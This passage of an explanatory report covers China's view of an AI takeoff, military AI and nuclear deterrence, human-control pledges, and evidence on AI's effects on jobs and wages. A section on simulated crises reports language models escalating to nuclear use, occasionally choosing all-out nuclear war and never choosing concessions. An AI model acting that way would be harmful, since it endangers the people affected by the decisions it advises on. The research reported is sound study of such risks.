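Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so shortening it further would gain little.

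They also emphasise different causes of war. Kreps is mainly concerned with hidden information, while Brundage fears that a state will strike before it is too late, which is a commitment problem. Reaching AGI faster could leave less time for misjudgement, but it could also make the shift in power more sudden. Even the benefit of less time for misjudgement depends on openness, which states in a race have reason to avoid. Kreps acknowledges this problem. A country that revealed its progress while its rival hid its own might be worse off. Brundage also wants more openness, through audits and shared standards, so the case for openness between rivals is stronger than the case for going faster.

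### Does China expect a takeoff?

A country that does not expect AGI soon has little reason to attack a rival that is about to build it. *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US leaders are* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also work on self-improving AI but think a takeoff, the point at which such progress becomes extremely fast, is still far off. They have less computing power than their American competitors and have progressed more slowly. Chinese policymakers appear to share this view and concentrate on securing supplies and spreading the use of AI. Mazarr likewise finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition.

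Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also doubt that the American government has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

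These are outsiders' interpretations of what Chinese officials and companies say and do in public, so they would not reveal a secret programme. Beijing may also be changing its mind. Chan reports that President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, and that the head of China's main security agency warned that AI could help adversaries attack critical infrastructure. Fear of accidents and cyberattacks is different from fear that America will soon dominate the world, but China also worries that the United States will use AI to strengthen its weapons.

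Even if Chinese leaders came to expect AGI soon, they might not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that they could let the United States build it first, copy its work and try to put it to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and they would prioritize spying. It would be more dangerous if they dismissed a takeoff for years and then concluded, with little warning, that it had begun and that they were too far behind to copy it.

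The United States might also be the attacker. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, has urged officials to hold an exercise on when and how the country might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. CNAS (2026) also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. The proposed exercise shows that American analysts take the option of attacking seriously, though it is not a plan to attack.

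Beliefs about the value of being first seem to affect how aggressive a response people would support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises do not show that this belief caused the preference, since people who already favour tough policies may also be more likely to believe in such an advantage.

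In the late 1950s, Soviet boasts led the United States to race to close a "missile gap" that did not exist, which shows that beliefs about a rival's lead can be badly wrong. The United States did not attack, so the case is better evidence that false fears cause arms races than that they cause wars.

With AI, much of the boasting comes from companies. Mueller notes that they have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do in order to attract investment, and that the American government has a small voice by comparison. A Chinese official who takes their claims at face value may see a threat that does not exist. The mistake may also be harder to correct than it was in 1961, when the United States learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Large data centres are visible, as Brundage points out, but knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing or how good the algorithms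 are.

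## Could military AI weaken nuclear deterrence or speed up a crisis?

The danger of nuclear retaliation gives the United States and China a strong reason not to attack each other's AI projects. This danger restrains them only while each believes the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Military AI could weaken that belief by helping an attacker find and disable nuclear weapons. It could also leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, or tempt them to hand part of the decision to machines.

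### Why second-strike capability steadies rivals

A state has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. States usually seek it by putting missiles on submarines, moving others around on trucks and dispersing their bombers. When both rivals have it, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to fire quickly for fear of losing its weapons. Leaders who receive a warning of an attack can therefore wait to find out whether it is real.

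In Kreps and colleagues' collection on the AGI race, Fearon argues that this capability matters more than the size of a country's army or economy. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could threaten the population behind them. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 7% as many people as the United States, but it can now deter an American invasion. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army may win if it cares more about the outcome. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

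### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's 20 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At least one launcher survives the other 64% of the time, and one may be enough to destroy a city. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of more than 99.7% against each.

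Missile defence can stop some of the weapons that survive. The table gives the chance that at least one warhead still reaches the attacker's territory, assuming that every surviving launcher fires.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Share of warheads the defence stops | Warheads per launcher | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | None | 1 | 64% |
| **99%** | None | 1 | 18% |
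| **No first strike** | 90% | 1 | 88% |
| **95%** | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| **95%** | 90% | 4 | 29% |

A defence that would almost certainly fail against a full attack may still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. A state can therefore feel threatened by a rival's defences and may respond by adding warheads.

Most real arsenals are much larger. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, estimates that China has about 550 strategic launchers, including silos that are still empty, and that Russia and the United States each have just under 800. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 550 launchers would have only a 0.4% chance of destroying them all. Empty silos still help the defender if the attacker cannot tell which ones they are. Britain and France have only about 96 launchers between them, so better tracking by an attacker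 would matter more to them.

Assuming that each launcher is found or missed independently may understate the chance of complete success. If one AI system did all the tracking, it might find every launcher or, because of a single flaw, miss many at once. The attacker would then have a better chance of complete success, but a failure could leave it facing most of the rival's arsenal.

### What AI would have to achieve

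To disarm a rival's missile submarines, an attacker would have to find all those at sea and destroy them at nearly the same time. Losing track of one would leave the rival with many warheads. AI might help find them by combining data from large numbers of sensors, a possibility that analysts call "transparent oceans". Fearon relays a suggestion that states could respond by moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where foreign forces could not follow them.

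Mobile launchers pose a similar problem on land. The attacker must tell them from decoys and know where they will be when its weapons arrive. Fearon relies on Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. But Geist's argument is about perfect tracking, and an attacker could become much better at tracking launchers without achieving that.

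Missile defence would have to stop nearly every incoming missile, including hypersonic ones that change course unpredictably. A country could not easily rehearse it at full scale, and a rival could get around it by smuggling in small bombs. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

A cyberattack could target the systems that carry launch orders or the weapons themselves. Fearon expects damage to communications to be temporary, so an attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were working again. States can also isolate these systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. But they cannot isolate them completely, because orders to submarines and mobile launchers must travel by radio or other signals. Fearon "would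 be surprised" if there were no clever way to secure these links, but this is a weaker argument than the one about physical attack.

Fearon concludes more broadly that AGI could not give a leader high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared forces. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. An attacker who believed it had a 99.7% chance of destroying each of 20 launchers would put its chance of destroying all of them at 94%. If the true chance per launcher were 95%, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 36%, and the attacker would discover the mistake only by attacking. A more capable AI could run better simulations, but they would still depend on assumptions about the rival that no exercise could confirm.

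This conclusion depends on the rival keeping its forces well prepared. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against today's forces, and that the speed of any response would depend on politics and organisation. A state that gained a sudden advantage might hold it for some time.

### Fear of a strike that would fail

Mueller and Brundage, in the same collection, are less reassured, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it may feel it has to attack first. It may also put its forces on higher alert, build more weapons or allow junior commanders to fire them, each of which makes an accident more likely.

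Fearon agrees with much of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more danger in an intense crisis where each side fears that the other is about to fire. He also expects states to build new weapons to restore their ability to retaliate, and Poseidon is some evidence of such an arms race. No state has launched a nuclear attack because it feared being disarmed, so the size of that danger is a matter of judgement.

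Cyber weapons could make leaders more cautious, because a side that doesn't know whether its rival has broken into its military networks can't be confident that a complicated attack will work. Fearon suggests that this could help slightly to keep the peace. But a leader who doubts that an order to retaliate would get through has a reason to give it early.

### Warning, advice and delegation

AI could give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI could improve early warning by processing satellite and radar data faster. But leaders might not use the extra minutes to think. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that works for nuclear restraint, fears that faster processing will also speed up military operations and leave less room for human oversight.

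How far officials should trust a warning depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If officials in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at one in 100, the same alarm appears 99% certain. Officials who overestimate the chance of an attack can therefore mistake a technical fault for proof of one. Better AI would help if it made false alarms rarer. With one false alarm in a million days, an alarm on an ordinary day would have about an even chance of being real.

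Officials may also trust a machine more than they should, a tendency known as automation bias. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) worries that commanders under pressure will receive lists of options written by algorithms and overlook solutions that are not on them. Where nuclear and conventional forces share networks, a state might also mistake a cyberattack on its conventional forces for an attempt to disable its nuclear ones.

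The extent of AI use in nuclear command is unclear. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's data analysis. In the War on the Rocks interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. Both accounts could be true if the command uses AI mainly to sort information. Neither is evidence that a machine can order a launch. AI can also do less risky work, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

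A state might still automate a launch to make its threats more believable. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Although that system was meant to guarantee retaliation, a state could also use automation to coerce an adversary. The adversary may doubt that a leader would start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but it can't count on that reluctance if the launch is automated.

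*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment on this idea. More than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public read about a Russian attack on Estonia in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the decision, and in the other an automated system would respond to any intervention. According to a summary in Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the automated threat made the public over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and made the politicians about 9% more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence.

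Most participants did not change their position, and reading about a crisis is very different from being in one. Still, the result suggests why a government might build such a system despite the risk of a fault, or pretend to have built one.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, with early studies dating from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by how the scenario was described.

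In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models led two fictional nuclear powers through crises over alliances, resources or the survival of a regime.

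Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose choice it had changed.

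At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme move to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

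GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games that had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, however, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

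These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. Payne's models played to win, some prompts told them that an opportunity might not return, and no official had to approve their moves. No humans played the same games, so the results do not show whether people would have been calmer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely ever to let a machine decide on a launch, and Payne says nobody proposes using language models this way.

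The results matter more for models that give advice. A model that never chooses a concession might leave concessions off a list of options, the problem Kimball describes. A model that seems restrained in ordinary tests might recommend escalation when a deadline is close. Newer models have replaced all three since the study, so officials would have to test the ones they use.

A better experiment would give officials the same crisis, provide a model's advice to some of them at random, and compare their decisions. Even that would leave out much of a real emergency. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a crisis.

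### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 review, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The review lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main recent statement |
|---|---|
| **United States** | In May 2026 it promised to keep a human "in the loop", in all cases, for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
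| **Russia** | In its 2026 report to a treaty conference, it stated that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| **China** | In 2024 it affirmed with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2025 it called for human control of all relevant weapons systems |
| **United Kingdom** | In 2022 it promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
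| **France** | In 2026 it cited its 2022 promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| **India** | In February 2026 it stated that decisions about nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" |
| **Pakistan** | It supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The wording of these promises differs in ways that could matter. The American and French promises cover both the information leaders receive and the launch itself. A policy that the US Congress adopted for the 2025 fiscal year covers only carrying out the president's decisions. Russia's phrase "decisive role" would allow a good deal of automation around a human decision. Governments have not agreed on what "in the loop" means, and a president who approves a launch within minutes, based on a machine-generated warning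 and target list, might still count as being in it.

In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

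On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

A United Nations resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice. Kimball proposes more specific rules, such as physically separating AI in early-warning systems from the authority to launch and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. Even if only one government adopted these rules, they would protect it from some of its own mistakes. Reassuring a rival would be harder, because the government would have to let foreigners inspect some of its most secret systems to prove that a human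 was still in control.

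## Is AI already costing people their jobs?

As of late 2026, employers' payroll records and monthly government surveys of workers show no large loss of jobs to AI across the economy. They do show fewer young people working in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, but economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

### Scoring jobs by exposure

Nobody can observe how many jobs there would be without AI, so most researchers start from exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change. The most widely used scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who rated the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. It counts as half if saving that much time would require extra software built on the model. A job with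 ten equally important tasks, four of which count fully and two of which count as half, scores 0.5. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations.

These scores describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Anthropic Economic Index instead counts how often people use Anthropic's model Claude for each kind of task. It also separates requests that hand over a task from those in which a person works through it with Claude.

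Researchers then compare employment in exposed and less exposed jobs before and after AI tools spread, a method called difference-in-differences. If employment falls from 100 to 95 in exposed jobs and rises from 100 to 103 in the others, the estimated effect is a loss of 8 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. It can also overstate the total loss, because a graduate who becomes an electrician when nobody is hiring programmers still has a job but widens the gap between the two groups.

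### What else changed in 2022

Most studies date the spread of AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time of several other changes that could also affect employment. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. Technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. A tax change that took effect in 2022 stopped American companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. Many office workers had also moved to remote work, which can make it harder to train beginners. Several of these changes hurt programmers and other office workers, whose jobs are also rated as highly exposed to AI, so a simple comparison could attribute the effects of all these changes to AI.

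The reasons companies give for layoffs are weak evidence of how many jobs AI has eliminated. According to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, American companies announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, or 4.5%. They have cited it more often since. But *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, suggests that some of these cuts were meant to free up money for AI investment or to undo pandemic hiring. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Announcements can also understate AI's effect, because companies can stop hiring without announcing it.

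### Young workers in American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

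Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

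This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly diverged between these occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The decline was steepest in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. An occupation one standard deviation higher on a measure of this tendency had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among the youngest workers, and the difference shrank with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than know-how from practice.

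The paper also compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for other differences between them. The table gives the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Differences allowed for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| **Sensitivity to interest rates** | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
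| **Remote work** | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| **Share of workers with degrees** | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| **All three** | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the result, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries. Leaving out computer occupations also makes little difference, which is evidence against the tax change or the technology hiring boom being the full explanation.

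Education is harder to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, and in that case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. We can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right.

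The timing gives mixed support to an AI explanation. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI rose 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022, so the boom cannot explain the other 17. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reports that with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier decline mostly to causes other than AI. An AI effect starting in 2024 is more plausible, because by then the models were far more capable and more firms were using them.

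### Do other American records agree?

Government employment records show a similar pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares industries within each state. In the 20% most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker estimates that interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

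In these records, hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing counts against the AI explanation, because few employers could have replaced anyone with the chatbots of late 2022. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT and suspects remote work, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements. They found that the link between AI and hiring shrank sharply, and often disappeared, once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The choice of data therefore seems to affect the result as much as accounting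 for remote work does.

National surveys show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, employment growth for the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, and the margin of error includes zero. The ADP gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than average and have more exposed jobs, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to the whole country.

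Data from a fixed set of firms also leave out any jobs that new companies create. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) looked for such jobs in official data on newly opened workplaces. In one comparison, industries better suited to AI had gained extra jobs at these workplaces equal to 5.7% of the industries' 2019 employment, but the standard error was just as large, so the true figure could easily be zero.

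### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores are the same for every employer of accountants, whether or not it has bought any AI. To test more directly whether AI was the cause, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used résumés and job advertisements to find firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI into their work. According to *Execution and Evaluation*, they found that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023.

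But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and employment at those that do may already have been on a different trend. SIEPR cites a study of American firms in which total employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, with the growth coming from those that spent most per employee. This may be because expanding firms have more money for software. The two results are compatible, because a firm can grow while hiring fewer beginners.

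In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of Danish workers' chatbot use to administrative data on earnings and hours. The surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and 7,000 workplaces, according to the study's 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbot schemes, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. They also found no effect in early-career jobs or among heavy users.

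This result is precise, and it conflicts only partly with the American findings. Base pay also barely changed in the ADP data, and the Danish results stop at about the end of 2024, soon after the American decline becomes hard to explain without AI. The findings still differ on early-career work before then. This may reflect differences between the two countries, or something other than AI may have caused most of the early American decline.

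### Why national totals hardly move

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the whole American labour market rather than particular groups. Its researchers measure how fast the mix of occupations is changing, because large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. They compare this pace with the pace of change when office computers and the internet spread. Their October 2026 update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

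A large effect on young workers could barely show up in such totals. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 held about 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and roughly 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which makes 4.2% of all jobs. If the number of those jobs had grown by 10% instead of shrinking by 11%, total employment would now be higher by about 0.9% of its 2022 level. Spread over three and a half years, that difference is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

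Unemployment figures can miss a fall in young people's employment for another reason. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* traces the decline in these occupations mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, for example from college. Some who don't make that move may stay in education or take a job in another field, and official statistics would count neither group as unemployed. Since 2022, unemployment has risen slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85).

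Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined recent graduates' unemployment in summer, when a problem should be easiest to see. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work. It did not jump in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu found some sign, however, of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

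Their finding makes a sudden collapse in graduate hiring unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because the survey includes too few recent graduates to detect small changes and counts a graduate who settles for a café job as employed.

### Signs of a wider effect in late 2026

Some newer figures suggest the weakness extends beyond the youngest workers. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* update for July reports that total employment in highly exposed occupations grew by only 0.1% in a year, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 3%, the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline.

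*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below where it would have been if its 2005 to 2019 growth had continued. The size of this shortfall depends on assuming that the old trend would have lasted. But white-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The report's researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this.

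Goldman Sachs economists wrote in December that AI's impact on jobs had become "increasingly visible" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *ADP Private Payrolls Miss As October Gets Revised Down*, 2026). They see weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and now find a statistically significant link between AI adoption and slower job growth across industries. But they also estimate that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022, relative to the wider construction trend.

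Boesler, in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*, reports official figures for 18 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had already identified as likely to be affected by AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, who benefit from a boom in health care, the fall was 1.6%. Customer service alone lost about 130,000 jobs, though call centres can also shrink because companies move them abroad. The bureau published its list in November 2024, about halfway through that year and before it had the year's figures, which makes the list more convincing than one drawn up afterwards.

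### Capability has risen faster than job losses

Almost all of these figures predate the strongest current AI systems. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

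An employer's labour savings are not proportional to such a score. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm gives an agent 100 projects. A person checks each result, which takes a fifth of the time needed to do the project, and redoes every failure. At a score of 2.5%, the checking takes as long as 20 projects and the failures add 97.5, for a total of 117.5, so the firm would be better off without the agent. At 41.3%, about sixteen times higher, the total is 78.7 and the firm saves about a fifth of its labour. At 80%, nearly double that score, it would save 60%.

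Even a firm that could save a fifth of its labour has reasons not to dismiss anyone immediately. It has to reorganise its work first, and it may prefer to let staff numbers fall as people leave. If a tenth of its employees left each year and it replaced none of them, it would need about two years to shrink by a fifth. It might also cut its prices, win more clients and keep everyone.

Many firms have not reached that point. Goldman Sachs's latest estimate is that 25% of American workplaces use AI. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey said AI had affected their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Companies bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the benefits did not show up clearly in productivity figures until the late 1990s. AI is spreading faster than personal computers did, so the delay may be shorter.

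The best data may also miss the first losses from this kind of AI. The projects in the index are freelance work, while the main ADP study covers full-time employees, so a freelance designer who loses half of their clients would not appear in it.

### Fewer computing students

Students may be responding to AI before most employers do. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment data from colleges. Over two years, computing programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students. Business Standard and other news outlets linked the fall to AI and the shortage of entry-level coding jobs.

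The enrolment figures reflect students' expectations, which may be too pessimistic. SIEPR notes that job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Visa policy could also explain part of the drop in enrolment in graduate programmes, which recruit many students from abroad.

Whatever the cause, the fall will make later studies harder to interpret. As smaller classes start to graduate over the next few years, the number of young programmers will tend to fall even if employers want as many as before. Researchers who count only jobs could mistake a shortage of applicants for a loss of work to AI. Starting salaries would help them tell the difference, since a shortage of programmers should push salaries up, while weaker demand should hold them down.

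## What happens to wages when AI can do most work?

Most firms have barely begun to use AI, so economists can't yet use employment data to work out what would happen to wages if it could do most of the work people are now paid to do. They rely on models, whose results depend mainly on whether there is some work that machines still can't do and on how fast the number of machines grows.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

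Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by capital, such as machines and software. New technology then affects workers in three ways. Machines take over tasks that people used to do (the displacement effect). Production becomes cheaper and the economy grows, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Technology may also create new tasks in which people have an advantage (the reinstatement effect).

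In a simple example, an economy with 100 workers produces $1,000 an hour and always spends equal amounts on each of ten tasks. People do six of the tasks, so together they earn $600 an hour. Then machines take over one of the six.

| | Output per hour | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | $1,000 | 60% | $6.00 |
| **One task automated, same output** | $1,000 | 50% | $5.00 |
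| **One task automated, output up 10%** | $1,100 | 50% | $5.50 |
| **One task automated, output up 30%** | $1,300 | 50% | $6.50 |
| **The same, plus one new task for people** | $1,300 | 55% | $7.09 |

In the fourth row, pay is 8% higher than before, although the labour share has dropped by 10 percentage points. Workers gain from this automation only if it raises output by more than 20%. The worst technology for them is therefore a mediocre one that replaces people but hardly lowers costs. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise write that "brilliant" automation is not the kind that threatens workers.

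New tasks do not always appear quickly enough to offset displacement. US employment grew more slowly in the three decades before 2019 than it had earlier. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. AI could weaken the reinstatement effect further if it learns new tasks as quickly as people do.

### A small estimate from 2024

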